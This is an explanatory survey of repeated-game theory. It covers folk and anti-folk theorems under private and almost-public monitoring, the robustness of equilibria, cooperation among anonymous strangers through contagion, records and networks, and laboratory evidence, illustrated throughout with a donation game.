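By the early 2000s, economists had folk theorems for nearly perfect signals, for independent signals and for players who can talk. They still did not know whether the theorem holds for private signals in general, without communication, and Kandori described this in 2002 as probably one of the best-known unsolved questions in economic theory. Sugaya (2022), in *Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Private Monitoring*, showed that with two players the theorem holds for almost every way in which the players' signals could depend on their actions, provided each player has enough possible signals. The players need neither communication nor a public random device.

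Sugaya (2011), an earlier version under the same title, covers any number of players and gives the conditions in full:

- The payoffs satisfy full dimensionality, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's theorem for three or more players.
- Each player has at least twice as many possible signals as there are actions in the game, added up over all players. For two players, it is enough that each has as many signals as their own actions plus twice the other's.
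- The signal probabilities are generic, which means that the theorem may fail in special cases but that almost any small change in the probabilities would remove the problem.

Under these conditions, players can sustain any payoffs in the interior of the feasible and individually rational set once δ is close enough to 1. In the donation game, each player needs 2 + 2 × 2 = 6 possible signals. The theorem therefore doesn't cover the version with only good and bad signals, although Matsushima's result does when the signals are independent. With the extra signals, a player can judge the other by a count that the other can't predict or manipulate in unwanted ways.

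The proof combines all the earlier ideas. Play is divided into long phases, and at the start of each one the players are indifferent between a generous and a harsh strategy. Within a phase they review each other's behaviour and form beliefs about what the other has seen. They also exchange messages, which are spoken in the first part of the proof and replaced with actions in a later part.

The main obstacle is the correlation between signals. Sugaya compares a phase to a year in which a player realises in November that the other player's count of bad signals is already good enough, and stops cooperating. No punishment scheme can prevent this after every history and still be nearly efficient. The proof therefore allows cooperation to break down after unusual luck, but controls when this happens. It divides the phase into stretches of T rounds, and each player repeats one action throughout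 each stretch. If player 2 sees unusually few bad signals about player 1 in one stretch, player 2 stops counting and imposes a fixed penalty for each later stretch in the phase. Player 1 should then defect, and player 2 sends a message to tell player 1 this.

This could lead to an endless chain of guesses. Player 2 can learn from player 1's actions what player 1 thinks player 2 has counted, player 1 can try to learn from player 2's reaction, and so on. The proof stops the chain by making the messages slightly unreliable. Usually, player 1's own signals indicate that player 2's count was normal, and the chance that this conclusion is wrong shrinks exponentially with T. The chance of a garbled message shrinks exponentially only with √T, so it is much larger. If player 2 then does something unexpected, player 1 attributes it to a garbled message and keeps the original conclusion.

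Player 1 usually ignores player 2's messages, because player 1's own evidence is better. When player 1 does follow a message, player 1 also adjusts later payoffs so that player 2 is indifferent about everything that happens in the rest of the phase. Player 2 therefore gains nothing by sending a false message. This happens so rarely that it hardly reduces average payoffs.

A player can send one of two messages without speaking by repeating one of two actions for about √T rounds, where T is the length of a stretch. The other player infers the message from the resulting signals. Sugaya sets T equal to 1/√(1 - δ), so at δ = 0.9999 a stretch lasts 100 rounds and a message about 10. As δ approaches 1, the share of time spent on messages approaches zero. If the receiver misreads a message, the sender will usually have seen unusual signals too. The sender then knows that something may have gone wrong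 and can make the receiver indifferent for the rest of the phase.

At this point each player's strategy is only almost optimal. The players therefore end each phase by again using their actions to report a summary of what they did and saw. Small rewards and penalties based on these reports remove the remaining gains from deviating. A player does best by reporting truthfully, because the penalty grows with the gap between the other player's actual record and the one predicted from the report.

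The theorem guarantees that such strategies exist for patient enough players but doesn't show that they are practical, and the phases must be long for the statistical arguments to work. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2022), in *Rate of Convergence in Repeated Games*, showed that under any imperfect monitoring structure in which all signals are always possible, the gap between equilibrium payoffs and the efficient frontier can't shrink faster than essentially √(1 - δ). Private signals or strategies can allow more cooperation than public ones at a given δ, but the same limit applies to them. At this rate, halving the gap requires cutting 1 - δ to a quarter of its value.

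## Which equilibria survive small changes in the assumptions

Many of the strategies that sustain cooperation under private monitoring depend on exact indifference. In the belief-free equilibrium of the donation game at δ = 0.9, players forgive just enough bad signals that the future gain from cooperating equals the immediate loss. If δ is actually 0.91, the gain exceeds the loss by about 1%, so each player would rather cooperate even after a bad signal. If δ is 0.89, each would rather defect even after a good one.

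Real players are unlikely to know δ this precisely. They may also misjudge each other's payoffs, meet opponents who use other strategies, or forget what happened long ago. An equilibrium that survives one of these problems may not survive another.

### When players do not know δ exactly

Cavounidis and colleagues call a combination of strategies a Blackwell equilibrium if it is an equilibrium at every δ above some threshold. David Blackwell proposed a similar criterion for one-person decisions in 1962. Blackwell equilibrium suits players who are unsure how long their relationship will last or what interest rates will be. It also suits firms and countries whose members differ in patience, because all sufficiently patient members can agree on the strategy.

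In the donation game, grim trigger and the one-round penance survive small changes in δ, since they work at every δ from 1/3 upwards. Tit-for-tat does not, because its punishments are credible only at δ = 1/3.

Randomising is much harder to reconcile with this requirement. Suppose a player is willing to randomise between two actions at every δ in some range. The difference between the total payoffs from the two actions is

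d₀ + d₁δ + d₂δ² + …,

where d₀ is the difference in the current round, d₁ the expected difference in the next round, and so on. This sum must be zero throughout the range, which is possible only if every term is zero. In particular, d₀ must be zero, so both actions must pay the same today. In the donation game, defecting always pays 1 more today, so players can never randomise.

When players see every action, this matters only for punishments that involve chance. Fudenberg and Maskin made punishers willing to randomise by adjusting their later bonuses, but the right adjustment depends on δ. Cavounidis and colleagues therefore replace the minmax payoff with a modified one, which can be higher. It allows a random punishment only if each punisher earns the same in the current period from every action they might randomly choose. The folk theorem still holds with this change, under a dimensionality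 condition. In one of their examples, the ordinary minmax payoff is 1/2, the modified one is 3/4, and the lowest payoff that punishers can impose without randomising is 1. In the donation game, all three payoffs are 0.

Under public monitoring, equal payoffs today are not enough, because actions also affect which signals are likely, and later play has to respond to the signals. In almost all games without a public random device, players can therefore randomise only when playing an equilibrium of the stage game. This eliminates the small gain from occasional defection in the noisy donation game. A folk theorem still holds if the signals can distinguish different players' deviations even when no one randomises, but it covers fewer payoffs than the usual one.

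Some strategies fail the test only because very patient players would abandon them, and occasional restarts can fix this. In Levin's example, players cooperate after a good signal and defect after a bad one, which is an equilibrium only for δ between about 0.77 and 0.91. Suppose that after each round, a public random draw determines whether play restarts, with probability 1/10, in which case players ignore the past and cooperate. Today's signal then affects later play only 90% of the time, so players respond to it as if their discount factor were 0.9δ. This effective discount factor lies in the required range for every δ above about 0.86, so the strategy with restarts is an equilibrium for all such δ.

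Cavounidis and colleagues prove that if signals are private and independent given the players' actions, and every signal is always possible, the only Blackwell equilibrium outcome of the prisoner's dilemma is permanent defection. If anyone ever randomised or responded to an earlier signal, there would be a first round in which this happened. Everyone's actions would have been predictable until then, so the players' signals would carry no information about what their opponents had seen or would do. A player who might take either of two actions in that round would therefore have to be indifferent between them, which the prisoner's dilemma does not allow over a range of δ. So nobody ever randomises or responds to a signal, and both players always defect.

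The result does not extend to every game. Suppose two players can each attack or hold back. Each gets 4 if both hold back and 0 if both attack, while a lone attacker gets 5 and the other player 1. Signals are right 90% of the time. The players hold back in odd rounds. In even rounds, they always attack after a signal of attack and sometimes attack after a signal of restraint, so that each attacks half the time on average. Both actions then pay 2.5, whatever δ is. A player who attacks in an odd round gains 1 but gets only about 1.17 in the next round, because the opponent will then attack 94% of the time. Holding back is therefore worthwhile when δ is at least 3/4. (The paper gives a threshold of 18/23, but its payoffs imply 3/4.)

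### Small private differences in payoffs

In 1973 John Harsanyi defended equilibria in which players randomise. If each player's payoffs vary slightly in ways only that player knows, each may strictly prefer one action yet look unpredictable to the others. Theorists say that these small differences purify a mixed equilibrium if behaviour close to it is still an equilibrium once they are added.

This defence has a problem when players are supposed to act on information that does not matter to them. *(Ab)using Indifference* (Barton 2026) gives a general version of the argument, which is easy to see in the donation game. Suppose the cost of cooperating varies slightly around 1 from round to round, and only the player who bears it knows its current value. When the cost is just below 1, a player in the belief-free equilibrium strictly prefers to cooperate. A bad signal does not change this, because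 the signal affects neither the cost nor what the player expects the opponent to do. Players' actions therefore depend on their own costs and no longer on their signals, so defecting does not change how the opponent plays later.

Barton concludes that belief-free equilibria then allow nothing beyond stage-game equilibrium play. The same applies to the first round of each block in versions that require indifference only there. Strategies close to the original ones might still produce similar payoffs, but players would have to care about what their opponents had seen. Barton adds that the problem can be avoided if a player's signal is correlated with what the opponent has seen or directly affects the player's own payoff, since either gives the player a reason to act on it.

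Whether an equilibrium survives small payoff shocks can also depend on how much players remember. Bhaskar, Mailath and Morris (2008), in *Purification in the Infinitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, studied Ely and Välimäki's strategies when players see every action. They found that for almost all distributions of the shocks, no equilibrium with a memory of one round approximates these strategies. If players can remember every round, however, small shocks can purify any equilibrium in which every action always has some chance of being played.

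The same three economists found a stronger result for games in which players move one at a time and see everything. *A Foundation for Markov Equilibria in Infinite Horizon Perfect Information Games* (2012) describes a chain store that faces a new potential competitor in each period, who knows only what happened in the period before. In one kind of equilibrium, the store fights half of all entrants, which leaves competitors indifferent about entering. They are more likely to enter if the store gave way last time, which makes the store willing to fight. With small private shocks, competitors are no longer indifferent. Since the store is equally likely to fight whatever happened last time, they stop reacting to its past behaviour. The store then has no reason to fight, and a competitor enters in every period.

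This argument does not apply to the donation game, where players move simultaneously. Under grim trigger, each player defects after a defection because the other is about to do the same. Both therefore have a strict incentive to react to the past, and small payoff shocks do not remove it.

### Opponents who use a different strategy

In the belief-free equilibrium above, every strategy, including permanent defection, earns the same payoff against the equilibrium strategy. Heller shows why this makes such equilibria unstable in a population. Suppose nearly everyone uses the belief-free strategy and a few newcomers always defect. At δ = 0.9 and an error rate of 5%, the row player's average payoffs are as follows.

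| | Against the belief-free strategy | Against permanent defection |
| --- | --- | --- |
| **Belief-free strategy** | 1.94 | -0.65 |
| **Permanent defection** | 1.94 | 0 |

Against the belief-free strategy, the newcomers do just as well as the original players, and against other newcomers they do better than the original players, so they spread until everyone defects. Permanent defection is evolutionarily stable, so cooperation does not come back.

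Evolutionary stability can be too strict a test. In some versions of rock-paper-scissors no strategy passes it, although playing at random is still a reasonable prediction of average behaviour. Heller therefore also uses a weaker test. An equilibrium fails this test only if a series of successful invasions leads from it to an evolutionarily stable strategy. In the prisoner's dilemma, permanent defection is the only belief-free equilibrium that passes. The argument also covers review strategies and, with some adaptation, Sugaya's construction.

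Equilibria that rely on beliefs can fail for a similar reason. In the equilibria that V. Bhaskar and Ichiro Obara developed from Sekiguchi's idea, players start by randomising between grim trigger and permanent defection. Permanent defection is therefore a best response to the other players' strategies, and it is the only best response to itself. Although these equilibria fail this test, Heller notes that small payoff shocks can purify them.

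Some evidence also suggests that people don't play belief-free equilibria. In theory, players in these equilibria forgive more when their signals are more accurate, but in a 2013 experiment by Matsushima, Tanaka and Toyama, which Heller cites, participants retaliated more severely.

Cooperation can be stable if signals are sufficiently correlated or if players can report what they saw. Heller leaves open whether any strategy can make cooperation stable when signals are independent and players cannot talk. The answer matters for competition law because, if no such strategy exists, firms whose signals are nearly independent would have to communicate to collude.

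### Limited memory

A player with limited memory has to sort past events into a manageable number of categories. Pęski (2012), in *An anti-folk theorem for finite past equilibria in repeated games*, proves that players can then do no better than play a stage-game equilibrium in every round, at any δ, if three conditions hold:

- There are infinitely many possible private signals, and they shade into one another. No division of them into two groups separates clearly different beliefs about what the others did and saw.
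- At the start of each round, a player's memory distinguishes only finitely many kinds of past.
- Small private shocks affect payoffs in every round.

Suppose a firm starts a price war if last month's sales were below 1,000. Sales of 999 and 1,001 are almost the same evidence about its rivals, so at the cut-off the firm must be nearly indifferent between starting a price war and not. A small change in its own costs could then change its decision, so the best cut-off depends on those costs. But by the time the firm learns this month's costs, it remembers only whether last month's sales were "low" or "normal", so it can't adjust the cut-off. A rule that reacts to this label therefore cannot be optimal.

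The timing matters because a firm that learned its costs together with its sales figures could consider both before forgetting the details. Pęski finds that strategies can then depend on the last round, but still not on anything earlier, provided the signals are rich enough.

Pęski's theorem does not apply to public signals, because a player who sees a good signal knows that everyone else saw it too. It also does not apply to independent private signals. If any of the three conditions fails, some games have equilibria in which play depends on the past. Pęski says it is unclear whether Sugaya's folk theorem still holds with payoff shocks, since its proof relies heavily on belief-free techniques.

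### Signals that are almost public

Mailath and Morris (2002), in *Repeated games with almost-public monitoring*, found that grim trigger often stops being an equilibrium when each player sometimes misreads a signal meant to be public, however rarely this happens.

In the noisy donation game, for example, the signal is good with probability 0.8 if only one player cooperates and 0.1 if neither does. Under grim trigger, a player who sees a bad signal starts to defect. Suppose this player is 99.9% sure that the other player saw it too, but then sees five good signals. Each is eight times as likely if the other player is still cooperating, so the player is now about 97% sure that the other never saw the bad signal. At δ = 0.95 it is then better to start cooperating again, but grim trigger requires permanent defection. If misreadings are rarer, it takes a longer run of good signals to change the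 player's mind, but such a run is always possible.

Strategies that use only a fixed number of recent signals avoid this problem, because old misreadings eventually stop affecting play and the players almost always agree about recent signals. If players strictly prefer to follow such a strategy when the signal is public, it remains an equilibrium when the signal is almost public. Levin's strategy, which uses only the last signal, is an example. *Coordination failure in repeated games with almost-public monitoring* (Mailath and Morris, 2006) proves a partial converse. If early signals can affect play forever, strict equilibria with a finite number of internal states typically stop being equilibria once the private signals are rich enough.

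Mailath and Morris cite work by Harold Cole and Narayana Kocherlakota, who found that in some versions of the prisoner's dilemma with noisy signals, restricting players to bounded memory drastically reduces what they can achieve with symmetric strategies.

The loss is much smaller when players see each other's actions almost perfectly. Players using grim trigger then need to remember only the last round, because it always shows whether the punishment has begun. A good-or-bad signal doesn't always show this, because a good signal can follow mutual defection.

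More complicated arrangements, such as taking turns to cooperate, are harder to sustain when players remember only the last few rounds. Those rounds may not show whether the players are following the agreement or punishing a deviation, and a player can exploit the ambiguity. Mailath and Olszewski (2008), in *Folk Theorems with Bounded Recall under (Almost) Perfect Monitoring*, solve this by setting aside regular announcement rounds. In the donation game, for example, every tenth round could be an announcement round, in which both players cooperate if everyone has kept to the agreement since the last announcement and defect if someone hasn't. A deviator can't cancel the punishment alone, because the other player will still defect in the announcement round.

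Mailath and Olszewski use more elaborate punishments to prove a folk theorem for strategies with bounded memory and essentially strict incentives. The same strategies remain equilibria when the players' observations become slightly noisy and private, as long as the observations stay highly correlated. Mailath and Morris announced a version of this theorem in 2002, but their proof was wrong.

### Whether the strategy or the payoff has to survive

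Defenders of the more fragile strategies can reply that a folk theorem is about payoffs, and that if one strategy fails after a small change, another may give the players nearly the same payoffs. Mailath and Morris accept this and note that their negative results don't limit the set of all equilibrium payoffs. For example, Bhaskar and van Damme, and separately Ely, showed that randomised strategies can approximate trigger strategies when signals are almost public. Mailath and Morris are not fully convinced by this, because players would have to randomise differently in situations that offer them the same payoffs.

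Mailath and Olszewski treat the folk theorem as a description of the payoffs that are compatible with players' incentives, not as a prediction of behaviour. They compare it to mechanism design, the study of which outcomes a set of rules can bring about. Someone who wants to know whether cooperation is possible may not care that the strategy has to change with every detail of the game. But Mailath and Morris point out that economists who apply repeated games usually propose and test a particular strategy, and for them it matters whether that strategy still works when the model is slightly wrong.

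## Cooperation among strangers who rarely meet again

In the games discussed so far, a player who suffered a defection could usually punish the defector in a later round. That isn't possible in a large market where people deal with someone new each time and don't recognise those they have met before.

Suppose ten people play the donation game in pairs that are redrawn at random before each round, so any two players meet in one round out of nine on average. Players see what their current partner does, but not who the partner is or what happens in the other pairs. Economists call this anonymous random matching. A player who defects will probably face a different partner in the next round, and that partner won't know about the defection.

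### Defection that spreads

Michihiro Kandori showed in *Social Norms and Community Enforcement* (1992) that strangers who rarely meet again can still cooperate. Under a contagion strategy, players cooperate until they defect or meet a defector, and from then on they defect against everyone. Defection therefore spreads through the group, and the original defector can be punished by players who were not involved in the first defection.

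If one of the ten players starts to defect, that player and their first partner are both defectors after one round. In the second round, these two meet each other with probability 1/9, and the number of defectors stays at two. Otherwise each turns another player into a defector, and the number rises to four. The expected number after two rounds is therefore 2 × 1/9 + 4 × 8/9, or about 3.8.

| Rounds since the first defection began | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
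| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Expected number of defectors | 2 | 3.8 | 6.3 | 8.7 | 9.7 |

Camera and Gioffré (2014), in *A Tractable Analysis of Contagious Equilibria*, express the strength of this deterrent as a contact rate, φ. This is the share of rounds in which a defector will meet someone who still cooperates, with earlier rounds weighted more heavily. A player who starts to defect gets 3 in those rounds and 0 in the others, for an average of 3φ. Nobody wants to start as long as

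3φ ≤ 2.

At δ = 0.9, φ is about 0.28, so defecting yields 0.83 on average, while cooperating yields 2. The condition holds when δ is at least about 0.68, compared with 1/3 for two players who always meet each other. Players in a much larger group need to be only somewhat more patient, because the number of defectors nearly doubles each round at first. With 1,000 players, the threshold is about 0.89.

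### Whether players want to spread it

The threat is credible only if players who have met a defector actually defect afterward. Defecting gives them 1 more in the current round, but it also spreads the contagion, which reduces their own payoffs later.

If a player who meets the first defector in round 1 defects in round 2, there will probably be four defectors in round 3. Cooperating in round 2 instead gives up a payoff of 1 but usually keeps the number to three. At δ = 0.9, this delay is worth about 0.87 in later payoffs, which is less than the 1 given up. Above a δ of about 0.96, it is worth more than 1, so the player would rather cooperate and slow the contagion. Simple contagion therefore works in this group only when δ is between about 0.68 and 0.96.

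Kandori dealt with this by assuming a large enough loss from cooperating with a defector. In the ten-player game, contagion would be credible at any δ if this loss were about 1.8 instead of 1. But a player who cooperates to slow the contagion takes the loss only when they meet a defector, which rarely happens at first in a large population, so the required loss grows with the size of the group. Camera and Gioffré give a simple bound for a group of N players, where a loss of (N − 2) times the gain from mutual cooperation is always sufficient. For the group of ten, this is 16, far more than necessary.

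*Cooperation in the Prisoner's Dilemma with Anonymous Random Matching* (1994), by Glenn Ellison, gives a better solution by making the punishment milder. Suppose δ is 0.99 and a public random draw gives everyone a 10% chance each round of returning to cooperation. The players then weigh the contagion as if δ were about 0.89, which is within the range that works. Splitting the game into ten interleaved games, as in Sekiguchi's construction for private signals, has a similar effect without a public draw.

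As Wolitzky (2022) explains in *Cooperation in Large Societies*, defecting becomes more attractive as more other players defect. So if the punishment is just severe enough to make players indifferent about starting the contagion, those who have already met a defector will want to spread it. Sufficiently patient players can then cooperate fully in any prisoner's dilemma.

A single mistake can set off contagion, but in Ellison's version each outbreak ends, after ten rounds on average in the example above, so rare mistakes do little damage. This holds for a group of fixed size as mistakes become rarer. If 1,000 players each have a 0.1% chance per round of defecting by accident, a new outbreak begins about once a round, and the group will rarely cooperate.

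### A folk theorem without names or records

Contagion suits the prisoner's dilemma because defecting is always the best action in the current round. In other games, punishing can lower the punisher's own payoff in that round. Suppose buyers and sellers meet at random and sellers can deliver good or bad products. A buyer who gets a bad product in the first round should conclude that one seller cheated and that the next one is probably honest. The buyer therefore wants to buy again, although contagion requires the buyer to refuse.

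Joyee Deb and Julio González-Díaz solved this problem for some games. In their construction, play begins with a long phase in which deviations have no immediate consequences. A player who later sees a deviation can believe that deviations began long ago and have already spread, so it makes sense to join the punishment.

Deb, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *The Folk Theorem in Repeated Games with Anonymous Random Matching*, proved a full folk theorem that needs no records, communication or public random device. Full dimensionality is the only restriction on the stage game. The proof gives individual players different roles instead of relying only on collective punishment. In the donation game, for example, player 1 might be assigned to defect throughout a long block of rounds while the other nine cooperate. Each of the nine should then meet a defector in about one round out of nine. If one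 of them also defects, the other eight meet a defector about twice as often, and over a long block they can detect the difference without recognising anyone.

The theorem covers any outcome that anonymous players could produce and that gives everyone more than the minmax payoff. In one such outcome, player 1 always defects and gets a payoff of 3, while everyone else gets about 1.67. The theorem doesn't cover outcomes in which the others defect only against player 1, because they can't tell when they have met player 1.

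*Uniform Folk Theorems in Repeated Anonymous Random Matching Games* (Deb, González Díaz and Renault, 2013) shows that some members of a community can defect permanently while the rest cooperate, when players are very patient and ignore tiny gains from deviating. In a donation game between two equally large communities, everyone still gets more than the minmax payoff as long as fewer than two-thirds of one community free-ride. Each free rider gets 3, whereas a player with a fixed partner could get at most 8/3.

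### A few players who always defect

These results assume that every player is rational and that everyone knows it. Sugaya and Wolitzky (2020), in *A Few Bad Apples Spoil the Barrel*, allow for a small chance that any given player always defects. They prove an anti-folk theorem for anonymous players, which implies that rational players in a large population will almost always defect too. The theorem holds for every Nash equilibrium and every δ, so greater patience doesn't help.

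The proof uses the case of a rational player who defects in every round. The population then behaves exactly as if it contained one more permanent defector. Suppose there are 1,000 players, each with an independent 1% chance of being a permanent defector. The probability of exactly ten permanent defectors is 12.6%, and of exactly eleven, 11.4%. Since both numbers are quite likely even if nobody deviates, the group can't treat an eleventh defector as a sign that somebody has.

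This limits cooperation in the donation game. By always defecting, a rational player can lower the others' average cooperation rate by at most about 13 percentage points, which reduces the player's own payoff by at most 0.38 per round. But defecting adds 1 to that payoff in every round in which the player would otherwise have cooperated. In equilibrium, rational players therefore cooperate in at most about 38% of rounds on average. With a million players, the limit is about 1.2%.

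In the folk theorem, players are certain that nobody is bound to defect, whereas in the anti-folk theorem they don't know how many players always defect, and neighbouring numbers are almost equally likely. The anti-folk theorem would not apply if everyone knew that exactly ten players always defect, because an eleventh defector would stand out. The theorem is also weak in small groups. If each of ten players has the same 1% chance of always defecting, there is a 90% chance that none of them does, so persistent defection is strong evidence of a deviation.

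The theorem has a similar implication for competition between firms. In a standard model where firms choose quantities and demand is linear, Sugaya and Wolitzky find that total industry profits fall to zero as the number of firms grows.

### Recognising partners

Players who recognise each other can use a separate grim trigger with each partner, so a few permanent defectors do little harm. But the threat is weak if the same two people rarely meet. In the donation game, a player who defects gains 1 now and loses 2 at every later meeting with that partner. With ten players, the threat deters defection if δ is at least about 0.82, and with 1,000 players only if δ is at least 0.998.

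Wolitzky describes another result, obtained with Sugaya, for players who meet many people but seldom the same person twice. If (1 - δ)N is large and each player has a small chance of being a permanent defector, average payoffs are again close to those of mutual defection, even though players recognise their partners. Collective punishment fails for the same reason as before. Punishing individuals also fails, because each player learns only one partner's action per round and so the information limit on large groups applies.

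Gossip can solve this problem. If partners can tell each other what they think of everyone else before they play, each meeting conveys information about the whole population. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that a folk theorem then holds under permissive conditions, and players need to be patient only relative to the logarithm of the population size N.

Recognition and targeted rewards may not be enough to sustain cooperation in other games. In *Bad apples in symmetric repeated games*, Sugaya and Wolitzky (2023) extend their negative result to games in which a player who always takes the same action is sure to do better than the population average. For example, voluntary provision of a public good is impossible in a large group where some people never contribute, even if the group can reward particular individuals.

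### Labels, past actions and records

Strangers can cooperate much more easily if they know something about their current partner's past. Kandori's second main result is a folk theorem for communities in which each player carries a label, such as a reputation or a licence, that changes according to a fixed rule.

A simple version for the donation game labels each player good or bad. Players cooperate with good partners and defect against bad ones. Anyone who defects against a good partner is labeled bad in the next round, and everyone else is labeled good. A bad player therefore regains a good label by cooperating with a good partner who defects against them. This is the one-round penance from the discussion of renegotiation, carried out with a stranger, so the threshold is still 1/3 for any population size.

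The label has to reflect whom a player defected against, because defecting against someone with a bad label is not an offence. Players often lack the information this requires. Satoru Takahashi studied large populations in which players see only what their partner did in earlier rounds, not what that partner's earlier opponents had done before, so they can't distinguish a justified punishment from an unprovoked defection.

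One solution uses the same indifference as generous tit-for-tat. Each player always cooperates with a partner who cooperated last round and, at δ = 0.9, cooperates 63% of the time with one who defected. This makes everyone indifferent between cooperating and defecting, and nobody needs to know why a partner defected. But it has the same weakness as belief-free equilibrium, because players must respond to their partner's past without a strict incentive to do so. Deb (2008) notes in *Cooperation and Community Responsibility* that Takahashi obtained cooperation only in a restricted class of games.

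| What players know | Punishment | Lowest δ, 10 players | Lowest δ, 1,000 players |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Only their own past experience | Contagion | 0.68 | 0.89 |
| Also who their partner is | Separate grim trigger with each partner | 0.82 | 0.998 |
| Their partner's label | Defect against bad labels | 0.33 | 0.33 |
| Their partner's last action | Forgive some defections | 0.33 | 0.33 |

Daniel Clark, Drew Fudenberg and Wolitzky asked what behaviour limited records can support if players must strictly prefer what they are supposed to do. A record that depends on both partners' actions can support a wide range of behaviour, but a record of only the player's own actions supports much less. In the donation game, for example, cooperating lowers a player's payoff by 1 whatever the partner does, and its effect on the player's record doesn't depend on the partner either. A player who strictly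 prefers to cooperate with well-behaved partners will therefore also prefer to cooperate with badly behaved ones, so bad behaviour goes unpunished.

This changes if a player loses more by cooperating with a defector. Suppose a lone cooperator loses 2 instead of 1, and a better record is worth 1.5. Players then strictly prefer to cooperate with a partner who will cooperate, where cooperating loses them 1, and to defect against one who will defect.

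### False names and new identities

Records are less useful if people can lie about who they are. Deb considers two communities whose members, before they play, announce names that nobody can verify. She proves that patient players can still sustain any feasible payoffs above the minmax level.

In the proof, each pair of players shares a kind of password. Jack and Jill, for example, choose their actions at random when they first meet within a block of rounds, and those actions determine what they must do at their second meeting. An impostor who claims to be Jack doesn't know what happened at the first meeting and may take the wrong action. Jill then knows that somebody lied, but not who, so she punishes every member of Jack's community. She is willing to do this because the strategies keep her indifferent between punishing and not punishing. Deb compares this to medieval Europe, where merchants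 could hold a whole village liable for one member's unpaid debt.

People on the internet can often abandon a name with a bad reputation more easily than they can steal one with a good reputation. Wolitzky reports a 2001 analysis by Eric Friedman and Paul Resnick of such easily replaced pseudonyms. Anyone can leave and return as a newcomer, so the group can't treat a cheater worse than it treats a newcomer. If players sometimes make mistakes, this puts an upper limit on their payoffs, however patient they are.

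Groups can get close to this limit if newcomers always cooperate and established players sometimes defect against them. In the donation game at δ = 0.9, if newcomers are rare, defecting against them 37% of the time is enough to deter cheating. Someone who cheats and returns under a new name gains 1, then loses an expected 3 × 0.37 in the next round, which is about 1 after discounting. Honest newcomers face the same expected loss.

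Rating systems also depend on people reporting honestly. Gary Bolton, Ben Greiner and Axel Ockenfels found that eBay sellers in 2006 and 2007 often rated buyers soon after the buyers had rated them, especially when both ratings were negative. Buyers therefore had reason to fear retaliation if they complained about a seller. In 2008 eBay stopped letting sellers give buyers negative ratings, probably for this reason.

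### Networks

Many people deal repeatedly with a few neighbours instead of meeting strangers at random. These networks matter when information has to travel through them, but if everyone sees everything, the network makes no difference to cooperation in the donation game. A player with five neighbours can gain 5 by defecting against all of them at once but then loses 10 in every later round, so the threshold is still 1/3.

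In *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, Benso (2025) studies players who see only their neighbours' actions and can send messages only to them. Under the usual dimensionality condition, a folk theorem holds for all payoff functions if and only if the network is 2-connected, meaning that it stays connected when any single player is removed. In a line of three players, all messages between the two end players pass through the middle player, who could suppress or falsify them. In a ring, messages can travel in both directions, so no single player can block them.

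Players must also be unable to gain by falsely reporting a deviation. In Benso's construction, each message includes a new random number, which neighbours pass on. Players use these numbers to help trace false reports to whoever sent them. Once everyone knows who deviated, the group punishes that player and then rewards the others, as in Fudenberg and Maskin's proof. Communication can take many rounds, so players must be very patient. In a ring of ten players, the protocol sets aside 119 rounds for it, during which play otherwise continues as before.

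### Strangers in the laboratory

In *Cooperative Behavior and the Frequency of Social Interaction*, Duffy and Ochs (2008) tested whether contagion supports cooperation in practice. Participants played a prisoner's dilemma with a 90% chance of another round, in which contagion could sustain full cooperation in groups of up to 30. In groups of 14, those who kept the same partner throughout a game cooperated 54.9% of the time, compared with 7.5% for those who got a random partner each round.

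Cooperation rates in the two treatments were similar at first but diverged as participants gained experience. In the second half of the sessions, the rates were 63% with fixed partners and 4.5% with random ones. When groups that had learned to cooperate switched to random partners, cooperation collapsed almost at once. With random partners, groups of six did not cooperate significantly more than groups of 14. Telling participants what their partner had done in the previous round also made no significant difference, although in theory this information is enough to sustain cooperation.

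In *Cooperation Among Strangers Under the Shadow of the Future*, Camera and Casari (2009) found much more cooperation in groups of four that had a 95% chance of playing another round. They varied what participants could see and do.

| Treatment | Cooperation |
| --- | --- |
| See only the current partner's action | 59.5% |
| See all actions, but not who took them | 58.6% |
| See only the current partner's action, and can pay to reduce the partner's earnings | 74.2% |
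| See everyone's identity and past actions | 81.5% |

Camera and Casari attribute the difference between their results and Duffy and Ochs's to smaller groups, longer expected games and payoffs that favoured cooperation more. In a group of four, any two participants were paired in a third of all rounds on average, so the experiment provides little evidence about large populations.

Participants also punished differently from how the theory assumes, tending to defect against people who had cheated them personally and to ignore how their partner had treated others. This may explain why seeing everyone's actions without names didn't help. Many paid to punish defectors, which is never worthwhile for a purely self-interested player in this experiment. Camera, Casari and Bigoni (2012), in *Cooperative strategies in anonymous economies*, found that participants used a wide variety of strategies,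 that grim trigger described individual behaviour poorly, and that experience did not help people coordinate on cooperative strategies.

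## The objection that almost any outcome is an equilibrium

The folk theorems explain how cooperation can last, but they explain permanent defection equally well. Cavounidis and colleagues mention this as a common complaint about the theory: it typically can't rule out any combination of actions, so it tells us little about behaviour. The argument runs as follows:

1. A theory that predicts behaviour has to exclude some of the things that might happen.
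2. When players are patient, the folk theorem excludes only outcomes that give someone less than their minmax payoff.
3. Both cooperation and permanent defection give everyone at least that much.
4. The folk theorem therefore doesn't predict cooperation.

### What the theorem excludes in the donation game

At δ = 0.9, the donation game has a subgame-perfect equilibrium in which both players defect forever and get 0 each, one in which both cooperate forever and get 2 each, and one in which they follow the unequal arrangement, where one player gets 2.6 and the other 0.2.

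The theorem does exclude arrangements in which one player cooperates more than three times as often as the other in the long run. But someone who watches only the first ten rounds can't rule out any sequence of actions. Suppose the players follow any ten-round sequence and then cooperate forever, with permanent defection as the punishment for any departure. The player with the most reason to depart is one who must cooperate ten times in a row against constant defection. Including the later cooperation, this player averages 3 × 0.9¹⁰ - 1, or about 0.05, which is better than the 0 from refusing. So each of the million or so possible ten-round histories can be the start of an equilibrium.

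### Leaving the choice to conventions

Many game theorists accept the conclusion but don't see it as an objection. In the 2005 Nobel lecture *War and Peace*, Robert Aumann described repetition as an enforcement mechanism that makes cooperative outcomes achievable. On this reading, the theorem describes the outcomes people could sustain without a court to enforce them, and something else determines which one they get. Ken Binmore's *Natural Justice* (2005) proposes that fairness norms determine this, and that they evolved because they help people coordinate on one of the many equilibria of the repeated game that makes up their lives together.

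This description of the theorem is correct, but it means the theorem can't predict which equilibrium people will play. If two communities have the same payoffs and the same patience, and only one of them cooperates, the theorem can't explain the difference. It does still limit which conventions can last among self-interested people. A lasting convention can't give anyone less than their minmax payoff, and a cooperative one must reduce a defector's later payoffs. An observer can check the second requirement by looking at what happens to people who defect.

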